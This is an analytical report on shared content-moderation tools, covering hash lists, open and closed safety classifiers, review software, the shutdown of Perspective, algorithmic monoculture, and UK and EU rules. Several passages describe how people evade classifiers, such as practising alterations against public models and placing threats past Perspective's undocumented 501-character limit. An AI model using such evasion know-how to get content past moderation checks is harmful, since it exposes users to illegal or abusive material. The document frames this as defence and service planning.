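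The models may have seen the public prompts during training, which would make those scores too high. The new prompts may also have been harder, since they were less explicit than many of the public ones. Young acknowledges that his test can't separate these explanations. He wrote the new prompts himself, expecting them to succeed, and the small sample gives a margin of error of about eight points. All the prompts were English requests to chatbots, so a classifier for social media posts could do better or worse. Still, a drop from 91% to 30% is far too large for sampling error to explain, and it is a good reason to test a model on unpublished examples before a service relies on it.

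*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves relevant passages from policy documents and has two AI agents argue over whether a chatbot's response breaks them. A third agent then rates the response for rule-breaking and for practical danger, each from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe.

The best version of CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy on eight test sets, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 86% for WildGuard, a classifier with fixed rules. The model inside CourtGuard scored 85% when it reasoned about each case alone, so the debate and policy passages together added about two points. They require at least five model outputs for each decision.

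The better evidence for CourtGuard is that it adapted easily to a new task. Given a policy on Wikipedia vandalism in place of its original one, it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. A service could likewise change the policy to respond to a new kind of harmful post on the day it appears. But the tests didn't involve people trying to deceive CourtGuard itself, so they don't establish how well it would resist someone who could practise against it.

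### What services can do about evasion

Frequent updates shorten the time a successful alteration keeps working. With a hash list, a member can add the hash of a new version as soon as it finds one, as members did after the Buffalo response had formally ended. A service whose classifier reads a written policy can edit that policy within hours, though the edit may not be enough. The service should keep a private set of recent evasion attempts and test every update on them, because published examples can end up in later models' training data.

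Practicing privately against a public model is less useful if the service also runs a second detector of a different kind. In the earlier example, a person who tested 50 versions had a 92% chance of finding one that passed the public model. If the service also ran a private detector that independently caught 80% of such versions, the person's chance of getting a version past both would fall to about 18%. A hash list and a classifier are a better combination than two classifiers trained on similar data, which would tend to miss the same things.

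Keeping the threshold private also helps, but only with borderline cases. Suppose a public model flags posts that score 0.4 or higher by default, and a service secretly uses 0.2. The service will catch a post adjusted to score 0.3 but miss one that scores 0.05. The lower threshold will also wrongly flag more posts.

Reviewers can recognise an alteration that neither detector was built to handle, but they can't look at every upload. They are most useful for checking posts with uncertain scores, posts that users report, and a small random sample of the posts the detectors allowed. Without that sample, a service learns about a missed version only if someone reports it. When a reviewer confirms that a post is an altered copy of a listed video, the service can add the new version's hash to the shared database, and other members can find further copies without running a classifier.

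## How small platforms depend on shared tools

When a reviewer at one company adds an altered propaganda video to a shared database, a service with no reviewers can remove copies of it too. But the service is then acting on a judgement that its own staff didn't make and couldn't easily make themselves.

A service depends on a shared tool when it acts on the tool's results but lacks the means to check them, replace the tool or adapt it to its own rules. Many services use shared tools without depending on them in this way. A large company and a one-person website can match uploads against the same list, but a bad entry may do far more harm on the website.

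Facebook's counterterrorism lead said in 2020 that the company reviewed every hash it took from GIFCT's database. This presumably meant checking the content that matched, since a hash doesn't show the original video. Facebook also had its own detection tools, so it could have managed without GIFCT. But according to Just Security, a small company at a 2019 event on GIFCT's relaunch just wanted a "plug-and-play" list of hashes because it didn't have the capacity to moderate content itself.

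Relying on a list can still be sensible. Suppose a small site receives 500 copies of terrorist videos a year and finds only 20 of them through user reports. If a shared list would catch 400 and cause four wrong removals, most people would use it. But a site without reviewers can't tell whether the list causes four wrong removals or 40.

A small service can adapt GIFCT's database a little without hiring anyone. Members use the labels to choose which hashes to match against, so a cautious site could take only the hashes of attackers' footage and skip those labelled as glorification. That would exclude most of the database, because only about 13% of the hashes carried the label of a particular attack at the end of 2025.

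### JustPaste.it's month of work

JustPaste.it, a content-sharing site run by one man in Poland, is a rare documented example of a tiny service using GIFCT's database. Tech Against Terrorism published a case study of it. Connecting the site took about a month of work, with help from Facebook, which managed the database at the time. A one-person site has to put off other work to do this, while a company with 50 engineers can easily spare one of them for a month.

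The site later removed between 10,000 and 12,000 entries and reported that the matching was almost 100% accurate. At 99% accuracy, 100 to 120 of the removals would have been wrong, compared with 10 to 12 at 99.9%. The owner, who struggled to moderate Arabic content, could more easily see that two images were the same than judge whether an Arabic text promoted terrorism. His figure is therefore better evidence that the matching was accurate than that the matched material belonged in the database.

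Tech Against Terrorism was GIFCT's partner and mentored companies that wanted to join, so it had a reason to publish a success. Sites that gave up halfway are also less likely to become case studies. Still, this case proves that a one-person site can connect to the database and find a lot of material with it. The connection has also lasted. GIFCT listed JustPaste.it among the services with access in 2022 and named it again at the end of 2025. Only a larger sample could show how long the work would take without Facebook's engineers, or how many small sites would find it worthwhile.

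### Getting access to a list

GIFCT requires applicants to have a public ban on terrorist activity, publish regular transparency reports, and be able to handle users' reports and appeals. They must also show interest in new technical tools, commit publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. To use the database, members must then sign an information-sharing agreement and connect their systems. Members now also pay dues.

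In 2022, GIFCT called the effort needed to meet its criteria "significant and rigorous". Four companies joined that year, while 14 were still receiving mentoring. GIFCT has since replaced the mentoring with its own free advisory programme, which helps companies write policies and prepare transparency reports. GIFCT reports that in 2025, three companies in the programme published their first transparency report and six made a public commitment to human rights.

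These conditions keep out some services that need help, but they also protect users. If GIFCT dropped the requirement for appeals, a site could delete every match and give the people affected no way to object. BSR described a related dilemma in GIFCT's 2022 report, which is that the companies with the highest risk may benefit most from joining. A site full of propaganda and run by one overworked owner badly needs the list but would struggle to meet the criteria.

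At the end of 2025, GIFCT listed 23 services that had connected to its hash database or were connecting, seven of which belonged to Meta, Google and Microsoft. Even among GIFCT's 39 members, at least 16 were not on the list. The proportion of members with access has barely changed since 2022, when 12 of 22 had it.

OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* points out that a service needs both hash-matching software and access to a hash list to detect known child abuse images, and that not every provider offers both. PDQ, for example, is free software that comes with no hashes of abuse images. The Tech Coalition gives eligible companies free sublicences for PhotoDNA, but those companies still need a list to match against.

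A service can also lose access after it has connected. In July 2021, 14 companies could use GIFCT's database, some of which had received access before GIFCT had membership criteria. When GIFCT took over the database from Meta, it wrote a new information-sharing agreement and offered it to non-members only if they began the process of joining. Five of the 14 companies declined, and GIFCT ended their access. GIFCT had a good reason, since these companies hadn't shown that they met its standards, but their users lost whatever protection the database had provided.

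### Coop and the Kyodo case

Coop, ROOST's free review tool, organises the work that follows detection. It puts flagged posts and user reports into queues, applies each service's automatic rules, keeps records, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. Services run it on their own servers.

Sharing software like Coop creates less reliance than sharing a list, because Coop contains no judgement about which posts to prohibit. The Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023), which draws on workshops and interviews with about 50 professionals, similarly found that review queues are easier to share than detectors, because every service needs to manage its cases but services have different rules on hate speech.

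Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years, switched from its own review system to Coop in 2026. The old system had no queues and could group reports only by user, so the backlog kept growing. Staff also had to file every NCMEC report by hand. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), published in November, reports that Kyodo now runs Coop for $260 a month with six reviewers. In one week, Kyodo handled about 5,600 cases, 99 of them automatically because they matched known chatbots. It also sent 19 reports to NCMEC in under two weeks.

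ROOST describes the 19 cases as threats to children that would otherwise have gone undetected. This is hard to establish from a count taken after the switch, especially because Kyodo was already reporting cases by hand. The number of reports from the two weeks before the switch would have been a useful comparison. Kyodo's experience is stronger evidence that Coop made reporting easier. Its chief executive called the manual process "absolutely horrible", and a small team will probably file fewer reports if it dreads filing them.

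The $260 covers servers but not reviewers. At one minute each, reviewing the 5,500 or so cases a week that Coop didn't handle automatically would take about 92 hours. At $15 an hour, that would cost nearly $6,000 a month, about 23 times the server bill. Kyodo may pay reviewers more or use volunteers, but either way people still do most of the work.

Kyodo also needed a lot of help. Coop's documentation was incomplete when Kyodo began, and people from the ROOST community helped its engineers find errors and reduce the storage Coop used. ROOST arranged a session with NCMEC to improve the quality of Kyodo's reports. Facebook gave JustPaste.it similar help. Both cases show what a small team can do with expert help, but it would be harder to give 500 services the same attention.

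Kyodo has its own copy of Coop but still depends on an outside company for some detection. Coop sends Kyodo's content to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that runs on OpenAI's servers, so ROOST's claim that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's own systems is too strong. Kyodo can inspect and change the code that manages its queues, but it can't inspect the model that helps determine what goes into them.

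### OpenAI's child abuse classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, including images that aren't on any hash list. OpenAI announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier is free but not open. Organisations must apply for access, and those that OpenAI approves send images to it through an API. Because they can't download the weights, nobody can practise evading the model on a private copy, but services also can't retrain it or keep it running if OpenAI withdraws it.

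To be approved, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. According to ROOST, Coop is the only free tool that does both. A small service could therefore need Coop to qualify for another shared tool.

OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%, and reviewers would look at about 480 fewer harmless images. With that reduction, a team of two or three people might be able to review every flag.

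Three companies tested the classifier before release, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives their results.

| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material |
| invideo AI, a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier caught 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children |

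The 72% is the share of the strongest flags that were right, and the 90% is the share of prohibited material that the classifier found. A small photo-sharing site cannot use either figure to predict how many of its own flags will be correct. The testers were also OpenAI's partners, and SafetyKit had helped to develop gpt-oss-safeguard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

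OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works, with results by age, race and sex. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. At these rates, it would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images of Black children and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 in the other groups.

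A small service could hardly have discovered this gap itself, because it can't legally collect abuse images for a test. It can't correct the gap either. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more abuse images of every group, but it would also give reviewers more harmless images to check. User reports and hash matching may find some of the images the classifier misses.

Rodriguez and colleagues welcome OpenAI's disclosure because other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better. Two of the five authors, Camille François and Juliet Shen, work at ROOST, which distributes access to OpenAI's classifier through Coop. They therefore have an interest in praising the release, though they also draw attention to the release's most troubling result.

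A service that relies on the classifier is much better off when a weakness is published, because it can then plan around the missed images. But the card describes only the version OpenAI tested, and OpenAI controls any later version. A service with a few known cases of its own should record the classifier's scores for them so that it has some chance of noticing a change, but it should not keep the images longer than the law allows.

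### What free weights leave a service to pay for

Free weights save a service the cost of training a model, but most of the work of moderation remains.

| Task | What free tools provide | What the service still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | The weights | Computing power and someone to maintain the system |
| Setting the rules | Sample policies | A policy that suits the service, and tests of it |
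| Reviewing flags | Coop's queues | Reviewers who understand the language and context |
| Reporting child abuse | A connection to NCMEC | Credentials and someone to check the reports |
| Handling appeals | A place to record and decide them | Someone other than the original reviewer, ideally |

Suppose the climbing forum wants to check 20,000 posts a day with the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which needs a data-centre GPU. If renting one costs $2 an hour, running it all month costs about $1,460, more than five times Kyodo's bill for Coop. The forum could save money by using a smaller model or by sending the larger one only the posts that a cheaper classifier flags.

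If the model flags 1% of posts, the forum has 200 flags a day to review. At a minute each, that takes over three hours. If 5% of the people affected appeal, that adds ten reviews, which will probably take longer each. Two volunteers might manage this for a month and then start approving whatever the model recommends. The forum would then be relying on the model almost as much as if it had no reviewers.

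The forum might make better use of those three hours by carefully checking a random sample of the flagged items instead of rushing through all of them. If 20 out of 100 were harmless, the forum would know that automatic deletion was a bad idea.

Policies need upkeep as well. Professionals told the Atlantic Council's researchers that safety tools need constant maintenance because threats keep changing. A large company can give this job to a team, but at a small one the person who wrote the policy may also run the servers and may later leave the company.

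### When a provider withdraws

A small service can lose a tool when a larger company buys the business that makes it, and may then have to find another supplier or build a replacement. In 2018, Twitter bought Smyte, which sold tools against online abuse, and took those tools off the market. The Atlantic Council estimated from an initial look at market data that as many as a third of safety start-ups founded in the previous decade had been acquired.

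Free services can close too. Perspective, the tool from Google's Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is, will shut down after 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool.

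Perspective shows how easily others can come to depend on a free service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It was quick and covered 18 languages, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Users had to apply for access, as they do for OpenAI's new classifier, and Perspective's approval criteria were unclear.

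Depending on Perspective caused problems long before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without offering numbered versions that users could stay on. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a research collection of text prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.

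If a news site hides comments scoring above 0.8, an update that lowers scores could halve the number it hides, even though its rules and readers haven't changed. Its moderators might conclude that the discussion had improved. With a downloaded model, the site could keep the old version, run both versions on the same 1,000 comments and reset its threshold before switching.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and Hartmann and colleagues note that its documentation didn't mention this limit. A long comment that began politely and ended with a threat could therefore get a low score. Any user could have found the limit by moving an insult from the start of a long comment to the end, but a small publisher that trusted the documentation had no particular reason to try.

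The study by Hartmann and colleagues covers the effect on researchers, so it doesn't measure how many small sites the closure will leave without a filter. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one operator wrote that Perspective was their only toxicity tool and that they would think about it later. Others suggested general-purpose language models, which can follow a community's own rules. An operator who switches still has to choose a replacement, pay for it and test it.

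A site that uses Perspective should start testing a replacement before Perspective closes at the end of December. It can run both tools on the same recent comments, have a moderator judge a sample, and choose a new threshold. If it has saved no scores by the closure, it will have no direct way to compare the tools on its own comments. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will help, but text from research datasets may be very different from a local newspaper's comments.

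The site also needs to decide what happens if no score arrives. If its software holds every comment until Perspective responds, no new comments will appear on 1 January. If it publishes comments whenever the check fails, they will all go through, perhaps without anyone noticing that the filter has gone.

GIFCT's withdrawal of access and the possible end of support for an open model would affect services differently.

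| | A closed service, such as Perspective | A revoked list, such as GIFCT's | An abandoned download, such as gpt-oss-safeguard if OpenAI stopped work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service loses | All new scores | New hashes, corrections and feedback from members | Updates and corrections from the developer |
| What still works the next day | Nothing that needs a score | Matching against the service's own hashes | The whole model |
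| What happens later | The gap remains until the service finds a replacement | The service misses items that others identify | The model gradually falls behind new language and methods of evasion |
| What the service can do | Switch to another tool | Build its own list or meet the conditions for access | Retrain its copy or replace it when ready |

An open download gives a service the most time to respond when support ends, but the least warning that it needs to. Perspective's users will get errors when it closes, whereas an abandoned classifier will keep producing plausible verdicts. Suppose it catches 90% of breaches now and loses one percentage point a month as people invent new slang. After two years it would catch 66%, and moderators would still see a full queue every morning. They could detect the decline by checking each month how many user-reported breaches the model had missed.

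The professionals who spoke to the Atlantic Council worried that an open tool might have poor support from the start, or that its original developer might stop maintaining it. They wanted an organisation that could maintain such tools when their developers couldn't, and ROOST now does this for Coop. If ROOST ran out of money, Kyodo could keep using Coop, but the community that fixed one of its problems within two days might disappear. Kyodo would then need an engineer who understood Coop well enough to repair it.

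## What happens when many services share one baseline

If a developer abandons a classifier and it falls behind new slang, every service that runs it will miss the same harmful posts. Those services will also wrongly flag the same harmless posts. How much this matters depends on how similar the services' decisions become and how free each service is to decide differently.

### Floors, defaults and standards

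A shared baseline can be a floor, a default or a standard. A floor is a minimum that services add their own rules to. A default applies until someone changes it. A standard is what the law or a business partner expects.

| | Hash lists | Open classifiers and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | NCMEC's and the IWF's lists, since services that use them ban everything listed and much else | None so far, because a service can delete rules from its own copy |
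| Default | GIFCT's database, on a service that removes every match without review | Llama Guard's categories, PolicyLM-1B's threshold and OpenAI's teen safety policies |
| Standard | Matching uploads against known child abuse images, in the UK | None by name, though a draft UK code recommends detecting abuse images that no list contains |

Services can use the same list in different ways. Facebook reviewed what it took from GIFCT's database, so it used the database as a source of leads. A site with no reviewers in effect adopts GIFCT's inclusion rule as its own rule on terrorism.

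People can easily underestimate the effect of defaults because services are free to change them. Teams that have never tested PolicyLM-1B have no good reason to change its default threshold, so they will probably keep it.

### The theory of monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a shared algorithm could do harm even without such a shock.

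In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes. The firms choose in a random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both rationally use, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own recruiters. That firm would lose nothing by going back to its recruiters, and it would gain if its rival then did the same, because a less accurate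 rival more often leaves a strong candidate behind. The same is true for the rival, so both firms would be better off with recruiters. Making the algorithm slightly more accurate gives each firm a reason to use it, but both still hire worse people on average than if neither did.

The theorem requires that a firm does better when its rival is less accurate. It also requires that, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in each is better, on average, than the second. The theorem doesn't cover every shared algorithm, because one that is accurate enough will beat the recruiters even if both firms use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

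More importantly for moderation, the theorem assumes that only one firm can hire a given candidate. Services don't compete for posts this way, because the same post can appear on 20 of them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that sharing a classifier makes moderation less accurate overall.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied a risk that applies more directly to moderation, which is that one person may get a bad result from every decision-maker. They call this outcome homogenization. To measure it, they divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share they would expect if the failures were independent:

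H = P(every system fails the person) ÷ (P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …)

A result of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than expected by chance, and a higher result means that they do so more often than that. The basic measure assumes that each person deals with every system, which is roughly true of a news agency that posts its reports on every large platform, but not of someone with an account on only one.

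### Three services and one model

In a hypothetical example, someone tries to post the same item on three services, whose classifiers each miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly block 2% of lawful posts. The table compares the results when the three classifiers make independent errors and when they are copies of the same model with the same settings.

| | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
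| A harmful item gets past all three | 0.1% | 10% |
| A harmful item gets past at least one | 27.1% | 10% |
| All three block a lawful post | 0.0008% | 2% |
| At least one blocks a lawful post | 5.9% | 2% |

If three services use separate models that each miss 10% of items independently, the chance that an item gets past all three is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. The chance that all three catch it is 90% × 90% × 90%, or 72.9%, so the chance that it gets past at least one is 27.1%. If the services share a single model, an item that gets past one gets past them all, so the chance of getting past at least one and the chance of getting past all three are both 10%.

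Sharing a model reduces the chance that an item gets past at least one of the three services from 27.1% to 10%. That is the measure that matters most for material such as a video of an attack, which can do great damage from a single host because people can link to it from anywhere. But sharing also makes an item 100 times more likely to get past all three services, in which case none of them can warn the others.

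Sharing a classifier blocks lawful posts from fewer people, but the effect on each of them is more severe. Out of a million lawful posts, independent classifiers would block about 59,000 on at least one service but only eight on all three. A shared model would block 20,000 on all three, which is 2,500 times the rate expected by chance on Bommasani and colleagues' measure. People can usually publish a post elsewhere if one service blocks it, but they may have no alternative if all three do.

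The total number of mistakes is the same in both cases, since each service still misses 10% of harmful items and blocks 2% of lawful posts. Testing one service's accuracy would therefore not show whether it makes the same mistakes as the others.

Services that use the same scores still miss many of the same harmful items when they set different thresholds, because they rank posts in the same order. If three services set thresholds that miss 5%, 10% and 20% of harmful items, everything the strictest service misses also gets past the other two. So 5% of harmful items get past all three, compared with 0.1% if the errors were independent.

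### How much real models agree

Real classifiers fall between the two columns. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the original. These versions gave conflicting labels to 34.2% of the test texts, and the average pair disagreed on 8.3%.

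Gomez and colleagues compare the 34% to cases that a judge decides by flipping a coin. The comparison overstates the disagreement, because on average 86% of the versions agreed on each disputed text. The 34% would also grow if the researchers compared more versions, so the 8.3% is a better guide to how often two services would differ. Still, the human labellers had all agreed on some of the disputed texts, which makes it harder to blame the disagreement on difficult cases.

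The study's figures also show that the versions shared most of their mistakes on Social Bias Frames, a dataset made up mostly of implicit insults. The original model was right 64.1% of the time on this dataset. If two versions were each that accurate and made independent errors, they would disagree on about 46% of the texts. The average pair disagreed on only 8.7%, so each version repeated about 88% of the other's mistakes. Retraining a model with a new seed therefore changes some decisions but does little to prevent shared errors.

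These were small models built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and some of the test sets were designed to be difficult. The share of repeated mistakes could be quite different for newer classifiers or ordinary posts.

Models from different companies share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose language models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. In this larger set, sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a basic design added about eight.

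More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. If safety classifiers follow this pattern, services that each choose the best available model will make similar errors without agreeing to share anything. Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

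Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would be about 0.3% if the rankings were independent and 75% if every firm used the same model for the same job. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, but not all of it. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

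The multiple-choice measure doesn't work for classifiers that only answer yes or no, because two such classifiers that are both wrong must have given the same answer. Researchers instead need to know how often both are wrong about the same posts, which they can't work out from separate accuracy scores. In Young's 2025 test of open classifiers, Qwen3Guard-8B missed about 70% of the new harmful prompts and WildGuard-7B about 62%. From those figures alone, the share of prompts that both missed could be anywhere from about 32% to 62%. A service that wants to combine two classifiers should therefore compare their results post by post.

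### Whether different policies create real diversity

Policy-reading classifiers can reduce monoculture but may not eliminate it. If 100 services run the same weights with 100 different policies, their decisions will differ where the policies differ and the model follows them. A climbing forum can allow bouldering while a site for schools bans it. But the model may misunderstand the same content for both services. If it doesn't recognise a new slang word for self-harm, it will miss the word under either policy.

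The nearest evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who adapted the same underlying models to different tasks. They found mixed support for their expectation that sharing a model would make failures fall on the same people, and the results depended on the method of adaptation. Linear probing, which leaves the shared model unchanged and trains only a simple final step, consistently produced more homogeneous results than fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Writing a new policy doesn't change the weights either, so it may leave services with more errors in common than retraining would. This inference relies on evidence from different kinds of model, and a detailed policy could have more influence than a simple final step.

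In experiments on prediction tasks, Bommasani and colleagues found that training systems on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Two different classifiers could therefore share errors if their developers used the same public examples.

A service could test whether changing the policy changes which posts a model misses. It would collect 1,000 posts that two policies both ban and run the same model under each policy. If the model missed 100 posts each time and the misses were independent, it would miss about ten of the same posts both times. If it missed 90 of the same posts, using different policies would do very little to diversify its errors. The earlier test of image classifiers gives some reason to expect a large overlap, because the original model flagged more than half the images under a policy that allowed all of them.

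### How a voluntary tool becomes a duty in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that set out how they can do so. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) reports that the first code for services that host users' posts recommended checking for child abuse material with hashes and lists of web addresses. The code came into force in March 2025, and Ofcom has since proposed or adopted several additions.

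| Material | What Ofcom recommends | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | Hash matching | In force since March 2025; an extension to more services is before Parliament |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Hash matching | Ofcom decided on this in May and expected it to take effect in autumn |
| Known terrorist content | Hash matching | Before Parliament |
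| Child abuse images not previously identified | "Proactive technology" that can detect them | Before Parliament |
| A broader range of harms | Possibly proactive technology | Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 |

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, published on 16 November, announced the measures now before Parliament. They apply only to certain providers. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told MPs that Parliament has 40 days to object and that the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. The measures therefore can't come into force before January 2027.

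According to a UK government memorandum, the measures recommended in a code aren't mandatory, and a provider may choose alternatives if it can show that they are equally effective. But the law treats a provider that follows all the relevant measures as having complied. A large company can afford to run its own system and collect evidence that it works as well as hash matching. A small service would find that much harder, so the recommended tool may be its only practical choice.

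Politicians have described the measures in stronger terms. In June, a minister told Parliament that the intimate image measure set "a clear legal expectation" that services would use perceptual hash matching or equivalent tools (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026), a press release from the department responsible for online safety, announced that services "will have to" use hash matching, whereas Ofcom's own statement recommends it.

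A recommendation can also favour one operator. In its announcement on intimate images, Ofcom advised services to use a hash database "such as the market leader, StopNCII". Since no analyst checks StopNCII's entries, a service following this advice needs to review the matched content before treating the person who posted it as an offender.

DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a draft code titled "Proactive Technologies (unknown content)", which covers the detection of new abuse images. Hash matching can't find these, so in practice a service would need a classifier or something that does the same job. The UK is therefore close to making classifiers a standard for one type of content, though none of Ofcom's announcements names a particular classifier.

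Under the Act, Ofcom can also issue a "Technology Notice" requiring a provider to deal with terrorist or child abuse content if it considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026). In the same annual report on the notices, Ofcom said it planned to advise the government in spring 2026 on minimum standards of accuracy for the technology. Such standards could matter more than the choice of tool, because someone would have to measure how often the tool was wrong.

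### Why the EU's rules are different

The EU hasn't made hash matching compulsory. Its Digital Services Act prohibits governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post, though Smith describes the UK as moving away from that prohibition. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content requires services to remove an item within an hour of an official order. Authorities can also order services with a serious problem to take further measures, but the regulation as adopted doesn't let authorities require them to use automated tools.

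EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages, but a temporary exception allowed companies to scan them voluntarily for child abuse material. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exception, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exception lapsed on 3 April. On 23 July, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave final approval to restoring it, as the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports.

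The exception now runs until 2028, and detection remains voluntary. The EU has been negotiating a permanent law, and the IWF launched a campaign for it as talks resumed in Brussels. The law's treatment of new images will matter a great deal for classifiers. In its March position on the temporary rules, the European Parliament wanted to let companies search for previously unidentified material only in specific cases that someone had reported. Ofcom's new code recommends that some services look for such material without waiting for a report. A company could therefore need different approaches for its British and EU users.

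### The case for and against a legal floor

The main argument for a legal minimum is that voluntary checks leave gaps. If two of the three services in the earlier example check for known abuse images and the third doesn't, anyone can post any listed image on the third. Better checks on the other two can't prevent this, but a legal duty covering all three can, provided offenders don't move to a fourth service outside the law's reach.

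Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, made a similar argument in the DCMS press release. She called hash matching "tried and trusted" and said wider use would be a lifeline for victims whose images keep circulating. The IWF has an interest in the outcome, since it runs one of the lists that services could use to comply, and its *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* credits IWF evidence with shaping the rules. But the argument doesn't depend on the IWF's word, because context almost never excuses these images and auditors verified nearly every entry on NCMEC's list.

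The argument is weaker for terrorist content. The press release describes hash matching as a way for platforms to remove material "without anyone having to see it first". For known abuse images, removal without review spares reviewers from seeing them and rarely causes a mistake. If services treat terrorist videos the same way, they will also delete news reports and evidence of war crimes that contain listed footage. A duty to check uploads for such footage is easier to defend than a duty to delete every match, because a service that only has to check can still decide that a particular copy is lawful.

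Smith objects to vague duties. In a consultation that opened in June 2025, Ofcom proposed that some large platforms should find out whether suitable tools existed for detecting fraud and other illegal behaviour, assess them against Ofcom's criteria and use them if appropriate. Smith pointed out that human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear and certain, but this measure described how to evaluate the technology without setting concrete limits on how it should operate. Gomez and colleagues' results add to this concern, because if whether a classifier flags a lawful post can depend on a random seed, the person who wrote the post can't tell from the law whether a service will block it.

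Ofcom could reply that precise technical rules would soon be out of date and would push every service towards the same tool. A code that specified one model and one threshold would be clear, but it would also legally require the scenario in the "same model" column of the earlier table. A flexible duty leaves room for different tools, but only for services that can evaluate them.

People also disagree about whether the Act is working. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that the Act's supporters think Ofcom has been too slow and cautious, and that the Act has made no real difference. Critics complain of built-in over-removal and of chilling effects on small, low-risk forums. Both groups could be right if large platforms have changed little while volunteers who run small forums have become more cautious. Counts of removals alone couldn't settle this, because they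 leave out discussions that people never started and forums that closed.

A duty to detect new child abuse images could also leave many services dependent on one supplier, because few organisations can legally work with the images needed to train and test a classifier. On the day Ofcom announced its new measures, OpenAI released a free classifier, which smaller services may well adopt. In OpenAI's tests, it missed 38.7% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children. If three services all used it in the same way, the same 38.7% would get past all three. If they instead used three independent classifiers with the same miss rate, only about 6% would get past all three. But without any classifier, services would miss all such images except those already on a hash list or reported by users, so this is a stronger argument for developing several classifiers than for using none.
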